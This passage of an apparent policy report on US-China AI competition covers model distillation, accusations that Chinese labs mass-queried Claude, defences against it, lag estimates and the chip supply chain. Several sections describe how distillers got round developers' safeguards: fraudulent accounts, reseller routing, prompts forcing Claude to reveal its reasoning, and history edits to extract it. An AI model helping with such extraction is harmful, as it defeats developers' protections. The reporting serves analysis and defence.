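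Estimates of how much compute distillation saves across a broad range of abilities are rough. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of the reason. OpenAI's mini models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than their teachers, and people who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. These comparisons are of training data and model size, which don't convert neatly into compute. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes up for a several-fold difference in compute but not a tenfold one.

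Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 10, and distillation gives the follower a fourfold saving. The follower's 10 units now do the work of 40, so the gap shrinks from tenfold to 2.5-fold. If the leader then doubles its compute and the follower can't, the gap widens to fivefold. The saving applies only to abilities that the leader's model already has and the follower can access, so the follower has only its original 10 units to go beyond that model.

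Distillation passes the test better than inventing or copying because a weak model has more to learn from a strong one than the other way round. But it still requires chips. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, points out that a model usually needs large-scale training by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls on China, also accepts that a laboratory needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively.

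### The accusations of 2026

Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed. In February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). MiniMax's share was at least 10 million exchanges. Epoch AI converts this into perhaps 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into Qwen. In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026).

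The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* puts the traffic attributed to Alibaba at nearly three million exchanges a day at its peak, from more than 3,500 accounts. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives Anthropic's totals for several of the companies:

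| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | June to July |

The methods had also changed. Alibaba's operators allegedly added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Moonshot allegedly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' questions to Claude over ten days and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Anthropic can see the accounts and traffic on its systems, but linking them to a company takes some inference. The counts also don't measure how much of the material was used in training or how much it helped. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants the US government to punish distillation,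 so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The three agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's international name. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data it took from American models.

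If the agencies are right that DeepSeek distilled American models to train R1, R1 is a less impressive example of what a follower can do with proof of concept alone. But some details of their account are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek's campaign ran from late 2024 to mid-2025, yet they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it used, and those came out in August and September 2025. Neither can have helped to train the R1 that DeepSeek released in January 2025.

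China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day as groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a neutral and common technique and says that American companies have disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* adds that the ministry objected to security agencies taking sides in a commercial matter. The reply mostly defends distillation in general, and it doesn't address the specific charge that companies used fake accounts and disguised routes to get around the owners' restrictions.

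### Do Chinese laboratories also innovate?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan considers the distillation campaigns serious and wants to prevent them, but he told Congress that they "do not fully explain" the progress of Chinese laboratories, because distillation can improve a model only so far.

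Chan's evidence is a series of published techniques for getting more out of limited compute. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each part of a text to the others, which takes a lot of compute when the text is long. DeepSeek developed a version that does less of this computation, and Zhipu adopted it. Moonshot designed another that can handle up to a million tokens with far less memory. Chinese laboratories also rely heavily on models that use only some of their parameters for each token. They have worked hard on storing parameters with less precision, which saves memory but can reduce quality if taken too far.

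According to Chan, American researchers recognise these as real innovations. The papers are public, but they don't show how much of a model's performance came from its design and how much from training on another model's answers. For example, Moonshot credits the improvement in its Kimi K3 model to a new architecture and denies that it came from distillation, while the US agencies allege that it trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both accounts could be partly true, because a laboratory with a good architecture can still improve its model by training it on a stronger model's answers.

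### How the leaders try to stop distillation

A model's reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it teaches the student model how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Developers therefore try to hide it. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which was a way to extract the reasoning. OpenAI has reported disrupting an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models, and links part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation less productive but doesn't prevent it. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users from the start, and the researchers in Shanghai still found its answers worth training on.

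Developers can also try to keep distillers out. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the US agencies advise them to check customers' identities and look for signs such as accounts that run day and night or new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. Distillers respond by spreading requests over many accounts and buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. When a developer blocks one route, the distillers' software switches to another.

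For suspected distillers who get through anyway, the agencies suggest limiting how deeply the model reasons, varying its answers or quietly passing the request to a weaker model. The distiller's model then learns from worse material. Distillers have started to check the quality of the answers they receive to detect this. A developer that wrongly suspects a customer also gives them worse service than they paid for.

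There are signs that the defences work. Infobae reports that Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, found its protections too difficult and turned to an older model, Opus 4.6. In late November Reuters reported that better safeguards had helped to delay Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) bases this on one anonymous source, who also expected new American limits on overseas computing to delay the model further. The same week, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times its size. If true, this is the kind of progress that Chan describes.

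In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan expects defences against distillation to have an effect sooner than limits on computing, because the defences interfere with the post-training of intermediate releases. Limits on computing matter more for the large pre-training runs behind each new flagship.

One company's defences against distillation are of limited use if other companies leave their models open to it. When OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A follower can learn from any model that is better than its own at something, even if that model isn't the best available.

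The surest defence against distillation is not to release a model, since nobody can distil a model they can't query. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws in software. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, mentions only one case of distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. That may be due to stronger safeguards as well as restricted access.

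A developer that withholds a model gives up most of the income from it, which it needs to pay for the next one, and may lose customers to a competitor selling a slightly weaker model. Announcing the results also reveals that such a model is possible. But the developer can keep using the model for its own research while its rivals learn only from what it sells. If the leading companies held back their best models for long, distillation would bring followers up to the level of the products on the market, but the real frontier could be well ahead.

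### Theft

A rival that can't query a model can still try to steal it. Model weights are computer files, so a thief who copies them gets the whole model, without the losses of distillation. Arbel and Tokson consider AI companies easier targets than the government sites that hold nuclear secrets, because the companies keep their models in networked data centres and their security is often too weak to stop a capable state. They mention at least one known theft of proprietary data from a major AI company, and other breaches may have gone undetected.

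The difficulties that Gilli and Gilli describe with stolen weapon designs apply only partly to stolen model weights. A country that steals the plans of a stealth fighter still has to learn to build one, whereas running stolen weights takes only suitable chips and competent engineers. With enough chips, the thief could also train other models on the stolen model's answers, and the developer couldn't block its accounts or alter the answers. But the weights don't contain the training data, the software that produced them or the experience of the people who developed them. For the next model, the thief would have to build up those things itself or break in again.

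## How far behind are the followers?

Researchers usually measure how far a follower lags behind the frontier in months. To find the lag, they ask when the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. If a Chinese model released in July performs like an American model from February, the lag is five months.

A follower that matches the leader's level of five months ago may need more or less than five months to reach today's frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, and the forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead on some scale and gains 20 points a year, while the follower gains 10. The backward-looking gap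 is then six months and the forward-looking gap is a year. The two gaps are equal only when both sides improve at the same speed.

The forward-looking gap matters more for the winner-take-all view, because it is how long rivals will take to match what the leader has now. But it has to be forecast, so nearly all published figures measure the backward-looking gap instead.

### One model, several lags

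Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with results from 35 tests. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, and the oldest of those American models had been out for seven weeks. On these numbers Moonshot had more or less caught up, but 24 of the 35 tests covered vision or work as an agent, and Moonshot reported nothing on cybersecurity, long documents or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI ran its own difficult mathematics test, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

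The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that puts results from many tests on one scale. A simple average would treat easy and hard tests alike, so Epoch AI fits a statistical model instead. It gives each test a difficulty, which is the capability an AI model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. An AI model's index score is the capability that best predicts all its test scores. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

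A preliminary calculation by scaling01 put K3 at 155.5, between GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, which makes the lag 4.4 to 5.3 months. But the 90% range for K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2, roughly from the level of GPT-5.2 (December 2025) to that of GPT-5.5 (April 2026), so the lag could have been from about three to seven months.

K3's lag is much smaller on the Artificial Analysis index, where it ranked third in July, 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. More than half of that index's weight is on agents and short programming tasks, where K3 is strong. If the trends on each index continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on this index in late 2027 but never on Epoch AI's. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and Epoch AI's as a measure of general capability, which seems fair.

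The lag also varies by skill. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman (2026) that the US and British governments had jointly tested K3 and put it about six months behind in cybersecurity. Analysts disagree about programming. In April, Gradient Flow described the American advantage in coding agents as large and not closing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* later called agentic coding the area where China is closest. K3 came out between these two assessments, which may explain part of the disagreement.

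Looking forward, the most useful target is Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April. scaling01 estimates its score at 161. The general Chinese trend reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview came out, and Moonshot's own steeper trend reaches it in late December 2026, less than nine months after. Both lags are longer than K3's backward-looking gap of about five months, which Mythos Preview doesn't affect because K3 scored far below it. A sudden jump by the leader therefore doesn't change the backward-looking gap until a follower passes the leader's pre-jump score.

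### Why "2.7%" is a poor description of the American lead

The best-known figure of 2026 comes from Stanford University's annual AI Index, which put the top American model 2.7% ahead of its best Chinese rival as of March, according to MeriTalk. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the figure in Fortune. It is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464, according to *United States vs China* (Live Trading News, 2026).

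The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of 1,464, but that percentage is meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the lead would shrink to 1.6% without a single vote changing. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning, which is how often people prefer one model to the other:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

So voters would choose the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons. A year earlier, DeepSeek's R1 trailed by only 5 points, which means voters would have chosen the American model 50.7% of the time.

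Even a 56% preference rate can understate the difference between two models. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini by about the same margin, although the two are more than four points apart on Epoch AI's index. Many everyday questions are too easy to separate two good models. Arena predicts reasonably well which chatbot people will like, but it is a poor guide to which model can do a week of research.

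### What release dates hide

Epoch AI dates each model by its public release, so a finished model that a company is using only internally doesn't count. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before outside partners did. The public didn't get a model of nearly the same capability, Fable 5, until June. Dating the frontier by public release would therefore put this advance more than three months too late, though the February version may not have been finished.

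ChinaTalk raises the American lead from a measured seven months to about nine, because it assumes that Chinese laboratories hold their models back for less time before release. There is some evidence that they rush their models out. American companies also spend longer on safety testing, which scaling01 thinks could by itself hide another month of the lead.

Test scores also don't measure how much a model costs to run. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 finds that it reasons less efficiently than American models. If one model needs twice as many chips as another to do the same work, it is less valuable even if their scores are equal, especially in a country short of chips.

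### Steady, closing or widening?

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, though the lag has varied widely. Epoch AI also tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones. This comparison overlaps heavily with the first because the best open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese. The UK government's AI Security Institute makes a similar comparison, according to NDTV.

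| Period | Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models behind American | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Most of 2025 | Open-weight models behind closed | 6 to 10 months | AI Security Institute, in NDTV |
| Early 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro behind closed models | 4 to 7 months | AI Security Institute, in NDTV |
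| July 2026 | Kimi K3 behind American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 behind Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware |

On these figures, the gap narrowed in the first half of 2026 and then grew again slightly. The narrowing is probably real, since two organisations found it independently. But points don't convert consistently into months. Epoch AI's average gap of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

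Much of the disagreement about the trend comes from the timing of releases. The lag shrinks when a good Chinese model comes out and grows again with each American release, so accurate rankings can suggest that China has caught up or that it is falling away, depending on when one looks. K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July. The model got no worse, but by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

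Evidence that the gap widened in late 2026 is weaker than the headlines suggest. Claude Fable 5.2 had a large lead of 18 points over Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index in November, but that lead isn't comparable with the gap in July. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one for how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware also mentions a nine-month lag, which is an estimate of what could happen as American companies block distillation and Washington restricts rented chips. No one has measured a lag of that size yet.

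McGuire puts the lag at six to eight months and expects it to grow over the next year. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put it at six and a half months in December. The evidence best fits a lag of about half a year that dipped in early 2026 and has perhaps risen modestly since. That is far shorter than the several years for which Britain led in battleships and the United States in atomic bombs.

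### What 16 times the compute should buy

A lead of half a year is surprisingly small given how much American companies spend on AI. Goldman Sachs, as cited by Live Trading News, projected that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would spend $102 billion. The American total is 7.5 times the Chinese one, and that ratio isn't changing much because spending is growing at around 80% a year in both groups.

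The gap in computing power is probably wider than the gap in money. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies by about 60%. But these totals include spending on ordinary cloud services as well as on training frontier models.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how long a lead the American advantage in chips should produce. According to ChinaTalk's account of the estimate, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP estimates that this advantage, equal to four doublings, is worth about 13 months, or 3.25 months per doubling. It estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a lag of about 6.5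 months, close to the measured one.

Because the lag depends on the number of doublings, large changes in chip supply change it only modestly. If China doubled its compute while America's stood still, America's advantage would fall from 16 times China's compute to eight, and the expected lag would shrink by 3.25 months. To lengthen the lag by the same amount, America would have to reach 32 times China's compute.

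The estimate per doubling is plausible. Epoch AI reports that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, which means it doubles about every five months. If compute alone drove progress, a laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's chips would be almost 21 months behind. Better algorithms also drive progress, and a follower can get many of them without matching the leader's chips, so 13 months is a reasonable figure.

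The ratio of 16 is less certain. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of only 5.3. At 3.25 months per doubling, that ratio implies a lag of just under eight months. Chips alone would then explain nearly all of the measured lag, and distillation would have shortened it only a little. IFP's comparison of leading laboratories is more relevant, since models are trained by individual laboratories. But the AI Futures Project points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies, so the result depends on which companies are counted.

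IFP's own figures also changed within a few months. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an IFP report published in August (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), gave the United States ten times China's compute and a lead of about eight months. It cited an industry estimate that stopping unauthorised distillation could add another seven months. Together, these figures imply a 15-month lead from a tenfold compute advantage, whereas the later calculation gets 13 months from a sixteenfold one.

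### How much of the lag depends on the leader?

The least certain part of IFP's estimate is the half that distillation is supposed to recover. IFP based it on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1 into smaller models, which are weak evidence about a laboratory trying to stay near the frontier in every field. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* quotes a similar estimate from Saif Khan, that the gap could almost double without distillation. Khan co-wrote IFP's August report, so his estimate isn't independent support.

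ChinaTalk suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months from following. Laboratories buy specialised datasets and practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Sellers often charge far less for these a few months after the frontier companies have bought them, so a laboratory that waits can spend the savings on something else. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without an American frontier to follow.

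By contrast, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing it wouldn't greatly hamper Chinese laboratories. Western companies pay experts in mathematics, medicine and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning, while Chinese companies get similar material more cheaply from Western models. The essay doesn't consider losing this source a fundamental constraint. If it is right, Chinese companies could replace much of the lost data by paying experts directly.

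The next year may help to show how much distillation matters. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If IFP is right and the defences hold, the lag should grow towards a year. If the defences hold but the lag stays near six months, distillation mattered less than IFP thinks. A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because the US government tightened its rules on rented compute at about the same time, and that should widen the gap too.

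The answer also matters for what would happen if American companies slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese laboratories produce with their own chips, people and data from what they derive from the United States. A follower that relies heavily on the United States would slow down too, so a six-month pause wouldn't necessarily erase a six-month lead.

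### What Chinese developers think

Leading Chinese developers have been less confident about China's progress than many American commentators. In January 2026 Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening. Most measurements over the following months showed it narrowing, but his warning covered more than published models, and American companies had models they had not released. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that the country's AI leaders see Chinese researchers as expert at getting the most from a few chips but too averse to risk to define the next paradigm. Tang was more hopeful about researchers born in the 1990s and 2000s, if companies relieve them of the constant pressure to deliver products.

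Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, had said much the same in July 2024, before R1 made his company famous. He warned that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower". AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares this with a more recent decision by Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, to ban his AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported motive was to avoid angering the White House. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang also argued that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and would make it hard to get ahead.

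## Who controls the design and manufacture of AI chips?

American AI companies have several times as much computing power as Chinese ones. American firms design the chips that provide it but mostly don't make them. They rely on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany to produce the chips, and some of those companies have no real competitor.

Following one product from design to data centre shows who does what. Nvidia's newest AI system, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) describes it as six chips that work together. The most important is the Rubin GPU, an accelerator (a processor that does huge numbers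 of simple calculations at once). Each GPU combines two large dies (pieces of patterned silicon) with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. A standard rack, about the size of a wardrobe, holds 72 of these GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors, or CPUs.

### Designing the chip

Like AMD, Nvidia is "fabless", meaning it owns no chip factories. It designs chips and pays another company to make them. Its engineers decide how many arithmetic units a chip should have and how to supply data fast enough to keep those units busy. They describe the design in a specialised programming language, and software turns that description into a layout of hundreds of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The software also simulates the chip before manufacture. A mistake missed at this stage can delay the chip by months, because the factory needs new masks, the plates that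 carry the chip's pattern.

Three companies sell most of this software. Synopsys and Cadence are Californian, and Siemens is German, though its chip-design business grew out of an American firm, Mentor Graphics. The software has to suit the factory that will make the chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's GPUs, gives the software companies detailed rules for each new process, such as how close together two wires can run, and works with them for years before the process is ready. A newcomer would need those rules, and customers willing to risk an expensive chip on an unfamiliar tool.

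The design industry is indispensable but small. SEMI (2026), an industry association, puts its revenue at $5.5 billion for the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, its annual revenue is less than 3% of chipmakers' worldwide sales, which reached $795.6 billion in 2025, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026).

Designers also license technology from Arm, a British company that the Japanese investor SoftBank mostly owns. Arm licenses complete processor designs and an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor can carry out. Nvidia designed the processing cores of its Vera CPU itself but uses Arm's instruction set, so software for other Arm processors runs on it. Designers depend less on Arm than on design software, because Intel and AMD sell CPUs with a different instruction set, and a third, RISC-V, is free for anyone to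 use.

Several rich companies have entered chip design. Google has used its own accelerators, called TPUs, for about a decade, and Amazon has its Trainium chips. Both had outside help. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists Broadcom as Google's long-standing design partner and names Marvell and Taiwan's Alchip among the firms that have supported Amazon. Nvidia still took 93% of the revenue from server GPUs in 2024, according to Signal Integrity Journal's *Data Center Semiconductor Trends 2025*. That figure overstates Nvidia's share of AI computing, because TPUs and Trainium chips don't count as GPUs and their owners mostly use them in-house.

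### CUDA and the cost of leaving Nvidia

A rival with an equally fast chip still has to persuade customers to change their software. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs to do work other than graphics, which runs only on Nvidia's hardware. It includes a compiler that translates programs into instructions for the chip, tools for finding errors, and libraries of ready-made routines for common operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's engineers tune these routines for every new generation of chip.

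Most AI researchers don't write CUDA themselves. They use frameworks such as PyTorch, which can run on several makes of chip, so much of their code would still work on another make. But laboratories have written special routines for the parts where speed matters most, often directly in CUDA. If they switched chips, they would have to rewrite, tune and debug these routines.

Suppose another chip does the same work for 20% less, and switching to it takes 40 engineers a year at $500,000 each, or $20 million in total. A company that spends $100 million a year on chips would save $20 million a year, so it would need a full year to break even, and the switch might fail. A company that spends $10 billion a year would save $2 billion a year, 100 times the cost of switching. Switching is more complicated in practice, but this arithmetic helps explain why the biggest buyers have gone furthest in using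 other chips.

CUDA is a good example of the switching costs that Lieberman and Montgomery described, and it protects Nvidia best against the loss of smaller customers. Large customers often use other chips alongside Nvidia's. Observer notes that Google and Microsoft are running Nvidia's Rubin racks although they have their own accelerators. Sales of Google's TPU systems also contributed to Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue, which was 103% higher than a year earlier. AI models that write good code should lower switching costs further, though Nvidia can use the same models to improve CUDA.

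### Inside the factory

TSMC makes the Rubin GPU on a 3-nanometre process. The number labels the generation of technology and no longer measures any part of the chip. The raw material is a wafer, a disc of extremely pure silicon 30 centimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are the largest wafer suppliers.

The factory builds the chip in layers. For each one, a machine deposits a thin film on the wafer and another coats the film with photoresist, a liquid that changes chemically where light hits it. A lithography machine then projects that layer's pattern onto the resist. A developer washes away part of the resist, an etching machine removes the film where no resist protects it, and an inspection machine looks for defects. An advanced chip has dozens of layers and goes through more than a thousand steps, which take about three months.

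Making chips is so hard because of the number of steps. If each of 1,000 steps went right for 99.9% of the chips, only 37% would survive them all. At 99.99% per step, 90% would survive. The percentage of good chips, known as the yield, determines whether a factory makes money.

Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can make logic chips (processors rather than memory) at this level in volume. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced capacity. Its share of the whole foundry market, including much older and simpler chips, reached 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines were full.

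Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) reports that Samsung was already shipping 2-nanometre products in late 2025. Samsung therefore isn't nominally a generation behind, but its yield is a problem. Intel has modern factories in the United States but has mostly used them for its own processors, and it isn't among the ten largest foundries in the article's ranking.

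### How an EUV machine works

Short wavelengths of light can print finer details than long ones. Older lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, and chipmakers stretched them a long way by exposing the same layer several times, at the price of extra steps and extra defects. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. No ordinary lamp or laser produces such light in useful amounts, so the machine makes it from tin:

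1. A generator fires droplets of molten tin into a vacuum at 70 metres per second, according to ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines. The droplets are about 30 micrometres across, less than the width of most human hairs (IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, so that the next pulse hits more of the tin.
3. A much stronger pulse heats the pancake to 220,000°C, 40 times as hot as the surface of the sun (World of Photonics). The tin becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Its atoms lose up to 13 electrons each, as Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* explains, and give off extreme ultraviolet light.
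4. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it into the main part of the machine.
5. More mirrors direct it onto the mask, which reflects the pattern for one layer. The last set of mirrors shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer.
6. A moving stage shifts the wafer to the next position, accurate to within a few atoms, and the exposure begins again.

The latest commercial light sources repeat the first three steps 60,000 times a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the machine needs a vacuum and uses mirrors where older machines have lenses. Ordinary mirrors would absorb the light too, so Zeiss, a German optics company, makes mirrors with more than 100 extremely thin layers that each reflect a little of it. Even these mirrors lose roughly 30% of the light at every reflection, so less than 3% is left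 after ten mirrors.

The light therefore has to be very bright to begin with. ASML's first prototype source, in 2010, produced one watt, which was enough for customers to experiment with but much too little for a factory. The machines went into mass production only towards the end of the decade.

### Why only ASML sells one

The physics of EUV is publicly known, and much of it came from outside the Netherlands. *ASML Holding*, an encyclopedia article, says that ASML joined a consortium with Intel and two other American chipmakers in 1999 to exploit research by the US Department of Energy. The light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. The German company Trumpf supplies the laser, as described in its *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin*. An essay on ASML's annual report at longform.social calls Zeiss, also German, the sole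 supplier of the optics. ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

ASML's contribution was to make all of this work together reliably in a customer's factory. Its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon also researched EUV but gave up. ASML kept going through years of delays, partly with money from Intel, TSMC and Samsung, which bought shares in the company in 2012 and helped pay for the research. A new competitor would have to develop a light source, find someone to make the mirrors, and then persuade a chipmaker to lose production while it found the faults. It would also have to catch up with a company that spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025.

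ASML makes few EUV machines by the standards of most industries. It delivered 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and should make about 65 in 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026). In the third quarter it sold 17 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). The company expects demand to exceed what it can build in both 2027 and 2028.

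The destinations of ASML's machines are a rough guide to where chipmakers are building. Taiwan accounted for 32% of the company's equipment sales that quarter, South Korea for 31%, China for 23% and the United States for 13%. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, so the Chinese share consisted of older types of machine.

ASML has started selling a new kind of EUV machine, called High-NA, with wider optics that print finer details. DonanımHaber reports that Intel, which has already processed more than a million wafers with it, plans to use it for a new process in 2028. TSMC intends to wait until 2030 or 2031. Intel was slow to adopt the first EUV machines and lost its manufacturing lead to TSMC around the same time, so it has reason to hurry. TSMC can let Intel find the problems first, then buy the machines once they are worth the extra cost.

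### The other machines and materials

An EUV machine cannot make chips on its own. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers with resist before EUV exposure and develop it afterwards. It also competes in etching and deposition with two American companies, Lam Research and Applied Materials. A third American company, KLA, leads in inspection. Chipmakers spent $135.1 billion on manufacturing equipment in 2025, according to SEMI.

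Most advanced photoresist comes from a few Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm. A good EUV resist has to react to very little light and still leave clean edges a few nanometres wide, and a trace of contamination can ruin a batch of wafers. Chipmakers seldom change resists because they would have to adjust the manufacturing steps before and after the resist is used and test the results for months.

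*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds et al., 2026), a Rhodium Group report, treats design software, advanced manufacturing tools and materials such as photoresist as monopolies of the "G7+", which is the G7 countries and partners including Taiwan, South Korea and the rest of the EU. The grouping is convenient for measuring China's disadvantage, but it hides how its members depend on one another, as no single country has all three monopolies.

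### Memory, packaging and the finished server

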